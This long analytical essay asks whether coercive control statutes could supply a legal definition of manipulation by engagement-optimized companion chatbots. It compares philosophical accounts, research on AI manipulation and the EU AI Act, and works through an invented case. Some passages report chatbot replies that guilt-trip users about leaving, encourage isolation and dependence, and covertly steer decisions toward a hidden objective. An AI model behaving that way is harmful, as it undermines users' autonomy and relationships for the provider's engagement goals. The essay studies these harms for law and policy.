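# Can coercive control law define manipulation by engagement-optimizing AI?

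## Coercive control and engagement optimization in brief

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of conduct by which one person dominates another through fear, isolation, monitoring and the removal of everyday freedoms. The term comes from research on domestic abuse, and several legislatures have added the concept to criminal law since 2015. Engagement optimization, a term from the consumer software business, means training or tuning a product to raise measures of use such as session length, return visits or approving feedback. Both concepts are relevant to companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems that people use as friends, partners or confidants. Some lawyers and researchers who study how these systems talk to users see patterns they know from abusive relationships. If they are right, coercive control law might offer a definition of manipulation that AI policy could use.

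### From incidents to patterns

Criminal courts ordinarily ask whether a specific act, such as a blow, happened at a certain time and place. In *Coercive Control*, a review of the field, Stark and Hester (2019) repeat the observation that the typical crime could, in theory, be photographed. Much domestic abuse would be hard to capture in a photograph, because the harm is spread over years and any one moment of it may look trivial.

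In *Domestic violence perpetrators*, Hester and Westmarland studied 692 people, nine in ten of them men, whom Northumbria police in north-east England had on file for domestic violence. Of 2,402 incidents, 120 (5 percent) ended in a conviction. The researchers found no correlation between the number of incidents on a person's file and the likelihood of arrest. Incidents that officers had coded as high risk were not significantly more likely to lead to arrest either.

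Stark and Hester later summarized the finding by saying that, because police treated each complaint as new, a man's fiftieth offense was no more likely to bring a criminal sanction than his first. Fifty is a figure of speech, since the perpetrator with the most recorded incidents in the three-year follow-up had 44. The statement also extends a result about arrest to punishment, although the same study found that people with one conviction were more likely to get another. Their main point still holds, because officers met the same households repeatedly and the repetition itself made very little difference to how they responded.

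The records suggest that much of the trouble lay in the law rather than in the officers applying it. In around two-thirds of incidents, the police appeared to have no power to intervene because they saw no criminal offense and expected none. Where they did have a power of arrest, the records show them using it 91 percent of the time, though Hester and Westmarland distrust that figure and suspect poor recording. Most of what people reported was not a crime when each call was considered separately.

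The incident view also suited abusers. Stark and Hester cite interviews in which men in counseling used it to separate their violent acts from one another, so that each could pass as "not that bad". Women in health surveys instead described abuse by how often it happened, how long it went on and how many forms it took.

A pattern standard is a legal or ethical test that judges a course of conduct as a whole rather than act by act. It has had critics from the start, including some allies of the reformers. Walby and Towers, who had done much to document repeat violence against women, feared that focusing on intangibles such as "control" would waste the progress police had made on plain assaults. Others doubted that police and courts could prove a continuing course of conduct, or distinguish coercion from the ordinary ways men supervise how women cook and clean.

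Early figures from England give the doubters some support. Over 18 months in 2016 and 2017, police made 3,937 arrests under the new offense, but only 666 people faced charges. However, Stark reviewed 18 prosecutions and judged that courts were correctly applying the law to long histories that mixed several kinds of coercion and control. That is a small sample, and Stark and Hester acknowledge their stake in these policies.

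### Stark's account of entrapment

Stark gave the pattern its best-known description, but Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer (2020), in *Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, find the idea in earlier work by Dobash and Dobash from 1979 and Schechter from 1982. Stark's own early version was advice for lawyers defending women who had attacked their abusers. These lawyers could argue "battered woman's syndrome", a psychological account of the woman, but Stark (1995), in *Re-Presenting Woman Battering*, thought this reductive and potentially demeaning. He wanted courts to consider her ongoing situation, which could produce the levels of fear and isolation that hostages experience.

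Stark gave the full account in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*, which calls coercive control a "liberty crime". His examples range from food logs to the supervision of a woman's dress, speech and work. He distinguishes coercion, "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular response", from control, which is slower and less visible and consists of "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". When the two occur together, they produce what he calls a condition of unfreedom, which the victim experiences as entrapment.

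Stark therefore classed coercive control with kidnapping and hostage-taking, as a "capture crime". The wrong in these crimes is that the victim cannot leave, however minor any physical injuries, and it continues until the victim can. In *Defining Coercive Control in Law*, Wiener (2024) retells a domestic violence adviser's case that shows how little an abuser may need to do after the capture is complete. On their honeymoon, a man strangled his wife almost to death with a bathroom towel. For the next six years he never used physical violence on her, but when there was tension between them he put a towel on the table, and she gave in.

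Someone who saw only that scene would see a man and a towel, and would need to know about the honeymoon and the other evenings to recognize a command. The towel worked because an earlier attack had made the threat credible. Wiener holds that violence or the fear of it usually underpins control.

Stark and Hester estimate that in perhaps as many as a third of cases of coercive control, women become trapped without any notable violence. They also draw on a study of 965 separating couples whom an Arizona court had ordered into mediation. Among the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80 percent came from marriages with moderate to high coercive control and little or no physical violence. These are women's reports from one group of divorcing couples, so they cannot establish causation, but they suggest that counting only assaults during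 the marriage would have missed most of the women in greatest danger after it.

Stark acknowledged limits to the concept of coercive control. In Power and Control's interview *Evan Stark*, he called the hostage analogy "by no means perfect", and he thought the extended pattern of intimidation, isolation and control was present in about 60 percent of battering cases. He also tied the concept closely to inequality between men and women, and as late as 2018 he held that researchers knew too little to say how it works in same-sex couples. Hester was more willing to extend it. She and Catherine Donovan surveyed 746 lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in the UK and found coercive control among them too, experienced in similar ways. The question of how far the concept applies beyond the marriages Stark first described therefore predates chatbots.

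### What engagement optimization means

Engagement here means a count of user activity. The law review article *Against Engagement* (Richards and Hartzog, 2024) lists some of the actions that count, including picking up a phone, opening a link, scrolling, typing, posting and searching. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists the metrics that companies treat as primary signs of success, including session duration, click-through rates and traffic.

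Optimization begins when a company picks such a number as its target. Engineers make two versions of a feature, show each to a different group of users and keep the version that raises the number, which is called A/B testing. After enough rounds, the product drifts toward whatever holds people's attention, whether or not anyone at the company planned it. With an AI model, the number can also shape the training. In either case, the provider, meaning the company that builds or deploys the system, chooses the target, and users have no say in it even though they supply the data.

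Companies defend engagement metrics by arguing that people who spend hours on a service are showing what they prefer, and that it would be paternalistic to overrule them. Richards and Hartzog reply that a firm cannot use design tools, behavioral science and A/B tests to produce those hours and then present them as a free and independent choice. This is a good reply to the claim that high engagement proves benefit, but it does not prove harm, and Richards and Hartzog accept that some engagement is innocuous or even good for people. Someone absorbed in a hobby and someone who had meant to go to bed could both spend three hours on a service, so the number of hours is not enough to tell them apart.

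They propose a legal doctrine of "wrongful engagement", which would cover unfair, deceptive or abusive strategies of influence that a company uses to increase online participation. They had mainly advertising-funded platforms in mind, which show more advertisements and earn more when users stay longer. A companion chatbot may rely on subscriptions instead, so an extra hour of chat need not bring in more revenue, but subscribers still have to want to stay. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, considered this wider set of motives when it studied chatbots. Its researchers classified 37 kinds of manipulative design that can keep people chatting, paying and giving up data, according to 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots*.

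Most large platforms optimize a recommender feed, a scrolling stream of other people's posts or videos that the system selects and ranks. The interface around the feed makes stopping harder. Chen and colleagues opened accounts as European teenagers on all 17 of the services that the EU then classed as very large online platforms, and recorded 583 instances of designs that prolong use. Some designs entice users with rewards or curiosity, and others pressure them through a sense of social obligation. Autoplay and similar features lead people to continue without making a decision, while some interfaces obstruct users who try to stop.

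A companion chatbot can do all of this in words addressed to one person. It writes each reply in response to what the user has just said, and can draw on what the user said weeks ago. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organization BEUC, identifies memory, emotional mirroring, humanlike design and constant availability as the features that turn use into something like a relationship.

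*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), by two members of the team behind the platform study, reports interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. One young man told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once he was busy or his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation went on. A feed can offer a viewer another video, but it cannot tell the viewer that it fears being left.

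That companion was ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Five of the 16 participants had formed their relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, so a definition that covered only products sold as companions would have left them out. The study is small, and the researchers found participants partly through people who had posted about their AI relationships online, so it is a poor guide to how common such exchanges are. Readers also can't tell from a chat excerpt which metric, if any, the provider was trying to raise.

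### The question

Several writers have explicitly compared AI behavior to abuse. Claire Boine, a law researcher, told Scientific American that virtual companions do things she thinks people would consider abusive in a human relationship. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, likens some chatbot behavior to tactics of domestic abuse: intense affection early on, encouragement to withdraw from friends and family, and guilt when the user tries to log off. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) moves toward measurement with a codebook for labeling what AI agents write. Its labels for isolation, secrecy, surveillance, restricted autonomy and dependency come from coercive control theory, for which it cites Stark's book.

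McGlynn and colleagues also describe a problem similar to the one the Northumbria police faced. Automated content filters assess messages one at a time. Someone planning to stalk a woman can ask a chatbot about her workplace in one message and her daily routine in another, and neither request may trigger the filter, although the whole exchange is plainly dangerous. When the chatbot itself behaves coercively, they argue, the "cumulative pattern" marks the change from benign to harmful.

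In one exchange from Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a young woman told her AI companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people. The companion agreed that she should, and added that until then she always had it. A kind friend might say the same. But if the companion said something similar every time she mentioned other people, over months in which she saw fewer and fewer of them, the remark would seem less kind. Under a definition modeled on coercive control, whoever has to judge the remark would consider those months and what the conversation as a whole was doing to her.

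Whether such a definition can work for a machine is a separate question from whether the provider should be legally responsible for what the machine did. A court could accept that a record shows manipulation and still have to decide what the company knew, what it chose to optimize and what it owed the user.

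## What a definition of AI manipulation has to do

A court would apply a definition of AI manipulation to a record after something had gone wrong, while an engineer would have to apply it before release. Courts, engineers, regulators and researchers need a definition that meets four requirements. Coercive control law has to meet them at least as well as the existing definitions from philosophers, computer scientists and the EU.

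### Four requirements

The definition has to separate manipulation from persuasion, habit and care. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are useful only because they do. One of their examples is a program that orders math exercises so that students learn more, which is designed to change what students believe. Manipulation is harder to distinguish in companion chatbots. Someone who chats every evening may have a habit she enjoys, and a caring friend who says "call me any time" also encourages reliance.

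The definition also has to work without proof of what an AI system intends. People often tell a friend from a con artist by motive, but Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure an AI system's intent, or on how much of it should count.

An outsider has to be able to check from records whether an AI's behavior meets the definition. The records are mainly chat logs and, if a court or regulator can get them, the provider's documents about what it measured and trained for. Carroll and colleagues describe how hard such checks are with recommender feeds, because companies keep the systems private and have little reason to help with research that might embarrass them. A chat log is easier to obtain, since the user has seen all of it, but it covers only part of her life.

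Finally, a provider has to be able to tell from the definition, in advance, what to avoid. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). If the test depended entirely on how each user's life turned out, the company couldn't know whether a practice was prohibited until after it had engaged in it.

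### An invented case

Ruth, a healthy adult, moves to a new city for work and starts talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings. Over three months it sends her several thousand messages, forty of which concern the other people in her life. When she is too tired for dinner with colleagues, it tells her it is fine to stay in. When her sister is short with her on the phone, it says that some people find feelings hard to talk about. Several times it also says it is glad she came to it first. In these forty messages the chatbot says nothing false and never asks her to drop anyone, and a kind friend could have sent any of them.

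In the first week Ruth also confides in her sister and two friends. By the end of the third month she confides only in the chatbot. Suppose that the forty messages caused this change, that the provider had trained the model partly on return visits, and that nobody at the company meant to isolate anyone. Ruth knows throughout that she is talking to software, but she does not know that return visits were a training target.

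### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Their example is a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Some friends tempt her by parading martinis in front of her, and she can resist or give in knowing what they are doing. Other friends, who want her to stay sober, share articles about alcohol and weight gain where she is likely to see them, without telling her why. Susser and colleagues hold that only the friends who share the articles manipulate her, even though she agrees with their goal. On this account, manipulation need not lead to a worse decision, but it always does some harm, even when justified, because it undermines the target's autonomy.

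Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who writes about nudges, objects that hiddenness is too hard to define. Governments put graphic health warnings on cigarette packs, and he asks whether they must also explain the psychology that makes the warnings work. Susser and colleagues reply that people act on reliable assumptions. An ordinary smoker can guess roughly why the picture is there. If the alcohol lobby had paid for the picture in order to move people from smoking to drinking, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

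This reply helps with Ruth, who could read every message and still be mistaken about why she was getting them. She would probably assume that the chatbot's remarks about her sister responded to what she had told it. She would be wrong if training had favored such remarks because they bring users back. A skeptic could answer that everyone knows apps are designed to bring people back, so she had fair warning.

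The account has a larger problem with intent. Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden, and nobody at Ruth's provider intended that. They also call manipulation a "success concept", so proving it requires evidence of both the manipulator's intentions and the effect on the target. Because that evidence is often hard to get, they turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

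That is a reasonable-person test, based on what an ordinary observer would expect the conduct to cause, whatever the actor intended. It suits an AI system much better, and a provider can apply it before release. But it does not remove intent completely, because the observer must still expect manipulation, which Susser and colleagues define as intentional. Read strictly, their account does not cover Ruth's case. It covers the case only if a "manipulative practice" can exist without anyone intending to manipulate.

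### Faulty influence and careless influence

Robert Noggle's 1996 account, which Susser and colleagues summarize, counts some open influence as manipulation. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator moves a lever away from its ideal setting by deceiving, tempting or inciting someone. One of Noggle's examples is Satan openly tempting Christ in the wilderness.

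Noggle means the settings that the manipulator believes are ideal, but it would be hard to establish what a chatbot believes. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher, keeps most of the theory but defines the ideal settings by the target's own interests. Her version removes the need to know what the chatbot believes, but someone then has to decide what is good for Ruth.

If each message were judged separately, the chatbot probably wouldn't count as manipulative under either version. It is reasonable for a tired person to want to stay home and for someone to feel a little hurt after a curt phone call. But after three months, Ruth has stopped wanting to talk to a sister she has every reason to want in her life, and that desire is far from its ideal setting. The account counts this as manipulation if an evaluator compares Ruth's state at the start with her state at the end. Susser and colleagues would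 still object that bad influence is not always manipulation, since the friends with the martinis also encourage a desire she would be better off without.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. A manipulator picks a method that will produce the response they want, without caring whether the method shows the target any reason to respond that way. Someone who persuades, by contrast, wants the other person to see the reasons.

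Training on return visits fits this description well. It favors replies after which users come back and, unless the provider adds some other signal, gives no weight to whether they had good reason to. An investigator could establish this from the training target without any theory of the chatbot's mind, so Klenk's account covers Ruth's case directly. But it also covers many other practices. A shop that plays slow music because customers then linger is just as indifferent to their reasons, as is a video service that picks the next episode by predicted viewing time. Carelessness alone does not distinguish manipulation from ordinary efforts to form habits, and an investigator could not detect it from the chat log alone.

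### How coercion differs

Susser and colleagues take their definition of coercion from the philosopher Allen Wood, who describes it as the removal of acceptable alternatives. Their example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that longer hours will earn them more commission or by offering overtime pay, since they can weigh what she says and refuse. Threatening to fire them or pointing a gun at them is coercion, because it leaves them only one acceptable option.

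Coercion works only if its targets can think clearly enough to understand the threat and see that giving in is their best option. Afterwards, they can explain why they gave in. People who have been manipulated often can't explain their decision, because the influence affected how they made it. Susser and colleagues say people feel "used" after coercion and "played" after manipulation. By this standard, the towel on the table in Wiener's case was coercion, since the wife knew exactly what it meant.

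Carroll and colleagues define persuasion and coercion slightly differently. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. The two schemes give different results for guilt trips, which matter for companion chatbots. Suppose a chatbot tells a user who wants to log off that it will be lonely, and she stays but resents it. Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation. Susser and colleagues would say that she was coerced if she really could not resist, and otherwise that she was moved by a bad reason. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, she was coerced even if leaving would have been easy.

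Ruth is not a victim of coercion under any of these definitions. Nobody threatened her, and her sister would still have answered her calls. Her case raises doubt about whether coercive control law, which is built around coercion, can define manipulation at all.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues aim to describe manipulation by AI systems whose designers did not intend it. They identify four axes along which definitions differ and explain why each is hard to include, but they do not settle on one definition.

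A system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases the reward it receives in training. Let s_t be the user's state at step t, a_t the system's message and r_t the reward that follows. A system that learns to maximize only the next reward gains nothing by changing what the user will be like next month. If it learns to maximize the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, an early message can increase the total by changing later states, because those states affect later rewards. A system has what researchers call an instrumental control incentive when a causal path runs from its action, through some feature of the user, to its reward. In Ruth's case the path would run from the messages, through her having nobody else to talk to, to her return visits.

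The length of the horizon matters because no system can get a user addicted in one step. But an incentive to manipulate does not prove that a system acted on it. Carroll and colleagues add that a system could behave manipulatively by chance, without any incentive.

The intent axis is meant to exclude such accidents. They attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Henry Ashton, a co-author, had earlier proposed a test drawn from criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is difficult to establish for a chatbot because its model of the world is implicit and hard to inspect. But the axis is meant to separate chance from a "deliberate, systematic pattern", and a long record can help show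 whether a pattern is systematic. If the chatbot had urged Ruth to see people as often as it had excused her from seeing them, the forty messages would look like noise. If nearly all of them leaned the same way, chance would be a poor explanation, whatever was happening inside the model.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, but they see no general answer to what she has to be unaware of. It could be how the system was trained, how it makes decisions, or that it is operating at all. Asking users is unreliable, partly because people tend to agree with whatever the question suggests.

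For harm, they cite a proposal that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. If any one of the forty messages had not been sent, Ruth would very likely have ended up just as isolated, so the test oddly implies that no single message harmed her. We assume she would have kept her confidants if none of the forty had been sent, so the test works only if the "action" is the whole course of messages. Even then, an evaluator with a real record would have to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot, and people who move to a new city often lose touch with friends anyway.

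A definition that required all four axes would probably exclude Ruth's case, because nobody could prove intent. Dropping intent and keeping incentives, covertness and harm would probably include it, but Carroll and colleagues warn that this would also cover behavior that a system had arrived at by chance.

### Work since 2023

Later researchers have kept most of these ideas and made some of them measurable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) classes manipulation as the kind of persuasion that compromises a person's reasoning.

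*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) divides the problem into two stages. An evaluator first decides whether an influence is manipulation, based on features such as concealment, exploited weaknesses and personal targeting, and then decides whether it is wrong. An influence can be more or less hidden, and it can count as manipulation without having every feature. The paper attributes the idea of covert influence to Noggle, but this fits poorly with his 1996 account, which includes open temptations. The paper lists retaining the user as a hidden aim, so an evaluator would have some reason at the first stage to classify the conduct of Ruth's provider as manipulation.

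*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see, and measures the result by how far the user's beliefs shift. It cites experiments in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, even though nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. This definition is easier to check, because a researcher can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation. But the measured changes are short-term and come from everyday advice conversations. Ruth's opinion of her sister might barely change in any one evening, so a test like this could pass every conversation she had.

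### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU has already written a definition into law. Article 5(1) of the AI Act has prohibited certain AI practices since 2 February 2025, and points (a) and (b) cover manipulation and exploitation. For either prohibition to apply, every element in the relevant column must be present, with a plausible causal link between them.

| Element | Point (a): manipulation | Point (b): exploitation |
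|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behavior | The aim or effect of materially distorting behavior, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have | The aim or effect of materially distorting behavior |
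| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

The European Commission interprets these elements in its guidelines, which do not bind the courts. It says the prohibitions should be read narrowly, but it reads intent broadly. "Purposefully manipulative" covers a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if no human wanted it to. It also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so on this reading Article 5 does not require manipulation to be hidden, unlike the definition given by Susser and colleagues. Manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely significant harm.

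The Commission says that psychological harms "may accumulate over time and may not be immediately apparent", though it concedes that they are harder to measure. It says authorities can consider the cumulative effects of multiple actions when judging severity, and may give brief, reversible effects more weight if they happen often. When a system can seriously impair people's decisions, the prohibition does not depend on when the harm appears, as long as the harm is reasonably likely. The Commission gives addiction-like behavior as an example.

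All three points concern the harm and its timing. The Commission does not say whether messages that are acceptable one by one can together amount to a manipulative technique. It recognizes that techniques can have a compound impact, but there it means subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, each of which is already on the list. Its example of a companion app suggests a broader reading. The app uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behavior or harm to others. Such dependence would normally take many messages to develop, so the technique must be something like the app's behavior as a whole.

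In a contrasting example, a humanlike companion that makes users more engaged is outside the prohibition if it does not use other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. Making users more engaged is therefore not enough to breach Article 5.

EU lawmakers have since amended the article, but for other purposes. In May 2026 the Commission published its first required review of the prohibited practices, which concluded that the list needed no changes yet but marked self-help therapy chatbots for monitoring (Leon Smith, *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, 2026). In July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists two new prohibitions, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and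 on those that generate child sexual abuse material. It mentions no change to points (a) or (b). The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). They cover material that an inspector can often judge one image at a time, whereas Ruth's messages can't be judged individually.

Point (b) would not help Ruth. She is an adult without a disability, and the Commission says loneliness is not a "specific" social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it. The list also does not include vulnerabilities that emerge during use, such as growing dependence on the chatbot. If Ruth were 15, her age would bring her within point (b), and the guidelines describe a system that simulates human emotion and fosters unhealthy attachment in children.

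That leaves point (a), which the Commission says can cover the exploitation of loneliness. The requirement of a changed decision is probably not an obstacle, because the Commission includes changes in behavior and Ruth stopped calling her sister. A regulator would still have to show that losing her confidants was significant harm. Under the guidelines, social isolation can be significant harm in some cases and lasting harm typically is, but their companion app example involves suicide and violence. The regulator would also have to persuade a court that forty harmless-looking messages were a technique. A provider could learn from the guidelines before release that it must not make users dependent to the point of serious harm, but not whether replies that pass every individual check can add up to a violation.

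## Which coercive control wording to borrow

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act leaves open whether messages that are acceptable one by one can add up to a prohibited technique. Coercive control statutes settle the equivalent question for people by having courts judge the behavior as a course of conduct, in which the separate acts need not be crimes. The wording of these statutes otherwise differs considerably.

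Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which came into force in England and Wales in December 2015, created a coercive control offense that Wiener describes as the first specific offense of its kind in the world. Scotland's offense, in the *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018*, took effect in 2019. The Australian state of New South Wales followed in July 2024, when the offense in its *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022* took effect. California addresses coercive control through civil law. *Family Code section 6320*, as reproduced on the website Public.Law, makes it a reason for a judge to issue a domestic violence protective order.

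| Element | England and Wales | Scotland | New South Wales | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Repeated or continuous behavior that is "controlling or coercive" | Abusive behavior on at least two occasions | A course of violence, threats, intimidation, coercion or control, judged in its totality | A pattern of behavior, with isolation and monitoring among the examples |
| Relationship | Partners, relatives and people with a parental role for the same child, past or present | Partners and ex-partners | Partners and ex-partners | Parties to a domestic violence case |
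| Effect | Actual fear of violence on at least two occasions, or actual serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life | Likely physical or psychological harm | Likely fear of violence, or a likely serious impact on ordinary daily activities | Unreasonable interference with free will and personal liberty, as purpose or effect |
| Mental element | Knew or ought to have known of the serious effect | Intended the harm or was reckless about it | Intended to coerce or control | None, if the effect is present |
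| Defense | Believed the behavior was in the victim's best interests, and it was reasonable | The behavior was reasonable | The behavior was reasonable | No separate defense, but the interference must be unreasonable |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 14 years | 7 years | Civil order |

Until Parliament widened the English relationship requirement in April 2023, ex-partners and relatives counted only if they lived with the victim. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, gives "intimate personal relationship" its ordinary dictionary meaning, so two people who are dating may qualify without having sex or sharing a home. All four laws are still written for a relationship between two people. California's text mentions internet-connected devices, but only as tools one person uses to control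 another.

### Actual harm or likely harm

English prosecutors have to prove that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or that she suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted her daily life. In the CPS's examples of such disruption, she may have stopped seeing people, started harming herself or changed her route to work.

The requirement of alarm or distress is awkward because the CPS also warns that victims may not recognize the abuse, or may go along with it to cope. A woman who has lost all her friends may believe she is better off without them and feel no alarm, even though her life has been badly disrupted. If prosecutors could find no sign of fear or distress, they would have no case under section 76.

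Scottish law relies on a reasonable person's expectations instead of the victim's reactions. The court has to decide whether the behavior was abusive and whether a reasonable person would expect the whole course of behavior to cause the victim physical or psychological harm. Violence, threats and intimidation are always abusive. Other behavior is abusive if its purpose was to have one of five "relevant effects", or if a reasonable person would think it likely to have one. These effects are making the victim dependent or subordinate; isolating them from friends, relatives or other support; controlling or monitoring their daily life; restricting their freedom; and frightening, humiliating or punishing them. Prosecutors may bring evidence that the victim actually suffered harm, but they do not need to.

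This reasonable person has to consider the actual victim. The Scottish Government's notes to the *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018* say the court can take account of her particular vulnerabilities. Behavior that wouldn't bother most people can therefore count if it was likely to harm her.

New South Wales also tests for likely harm, "whether or not the fear or impact is in fact caused", but it recognizes fewer kinds of harm than Scotland. The behavior must be likely to cause fear of violence or to seriously affect the victim's capacity for ordinary daily activities, so distress alone is not enough.

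The obvious drawback of a test of likely harm is that a court could convict someone whose partner came to no harm and never complained. The test may also depend on the outcome more than it appears to, because a judge who has just heard how badly a victim suffered will easily conclude that anyone could have foreseen it. But the test lets people judge conduct before the damage is done, which is necessary for a definition that has to guide engineers.

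### Intent, recklessness and "ought to know"

Suppose a jealous man goes through his partner's phone every night and sulks whenever she makes plans. He has never thought of this as control and hasn't noticed that she has become frightened of him.

In New South Wales he would have a good chance of acquittal, because prosecutors must prove that he intended the course of conduct to coerce or control her. In Scotland they could rely on recklessness, which broadly means going ahead without regard to an obvious risk of harm. The Scottish notes give the example of someone who persistently demeans a partner and then claims to have meant no harm. In England prosecutors could show that he ought to have known about the serious effect on her, which the Act defines as what a reasonable person with the same information would know. A Californian judge could issue an order based on the effect of his behavior,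 regardless of what he knew or intended.

The New South Wales legislature was unsure of its choices, so it ordered a review after the offense's first two years. The reviewers must consider whether to add recklessness and whether to cover relationships other than those between current and former partners.

The argument for keeping intent is serious. Wiener holds that an abuser's desire to control his partner gives meaning to the separate things he does. Without that desire, a course of hurtful behavior might just be an unhappy relationship between two difficult people. English law leaves some room for intent, because prosecutors must show that the behavior was "controlling or coercive", and a court could take those words to imply a purpose. But the only mental element the Act spells out concerns the effect on the victim.

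The defenses exist because people sometimes restrict a partner for good reasons. The Scottish notes describe someone who takes charge of the household's money because their partner has a gambling addiction. Other examples are keeping a partner who is recovering from addiction away from certain people or places, and limiting the movements of a partner with dementia. Each of these could have a relevant effect, but a court could still find it reasonable.

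England's defense is narrower. The accused must have believed he was acting in the victim's best interests, and his behavior must have been reasonable in all the circumstances. He cannot use the defense if he made the victim fear violence. Under all three criminal laws, the accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt.

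### The missing definition

The *Serious Crime Act 2015* defines a serious effect, a personal connection and what someone ought to know, but not "controlling or coercive". New South Wales law has a similar gap. Its definition of abusive behavior includes "coercion or control" but relies on examples to explain the phrase.

The English drafters already had a definition of domestic violence available. Nick Clegg, then deputy prime minister, had announced it in September 2012 for use across government, and the Home Office published it in *New definition of domestic violence*. It covers any incident or pattern of incidents of controlling, coercive or threatening behavior, violence or abuse between partners or family members aged 16 or over. The abuse may be psychological, physical, sexual, financial or emotional, among other types.

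It then defines control and coercion separately. Controlling behavior is "a range of acts designed to make a person subordinate and/or dependent". The abuser does this by cutting the person off from support, exploiting their resources for gain, taking away what they need to resist or escape, and regulating their everyday life. Coercive behavior is an act or pattern of assault, threats, humiliation, intimidation or other abuse "used to harm, punish, or frighten" the victim.

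According to Wiener, Stark said he drafted both of these passages. The Home Office stressed that the definition had no legal force, but the UK's Office for National Statistics still explains the offense in nearly the same words (ONS, 2025). The main difference is that coercion is now "a continuing act" or a pattern of acts, so a single assault no longer fits.

Wiener thinks the 2012 wording was good because it started from what abuse is like rather than from existing crimes. She mainly objects to its inclusion of family members, since a teenager who abuses a parent is doing something quite different from a man who dominates his wife. She criticizes the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 much more strongly. The Act gives public bodies in England and Wales a statutory definition of domestic abuse, which lists controlling or coercive behavior as one of five kinds of abuse, alongside physical or sexual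 abuse, threats, economic abuse and psychological abuse. Wiener considers this a category mistake because coercive control is the "wrapper" around the other four.

The 2012 definition is most useful for software because it separates control from coercion. Nobody assaulted or threatened Ruth, so only the passage on control could apply to her. But that passage covers acts "designed to" make someone dependent, which again requires proof of purpose.

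### A list of effects or an open phrase

California law defines coercive control in general terms, as any pattern of behavior that is meant to unreasonably restrict someone's "free will and personal liberty" or that has this effect. A judge can apply those words to almost any tactic, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but they give people very little warning of what is prohibited. The Daily Journal's *Coercive control in domestic violence restraining orders* calls the definition so broad that the statute has to add examples to clarify it. The examples include isolating someone from friends and relatives, depriving them of basic necessities, monitoring their communications or finances, and reproductive coercion.

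Scotland's approach is more precise. The five relevant effects are a closed list, so a prosecutor who relies on effects has to identify at least one of them. The description of abusive behavior remains open, so a court can still decide that something was abusive in another way. The list also covers effects rather than tactics, which is useful because abusers tailor their tactics to the victim. A police officer told Wiener about a woman whose partner made her eat from a dog bowl on the kitchen floor. A drafter would not have thought to list that tactic, but the list covers it because humiliation is one of the effects.

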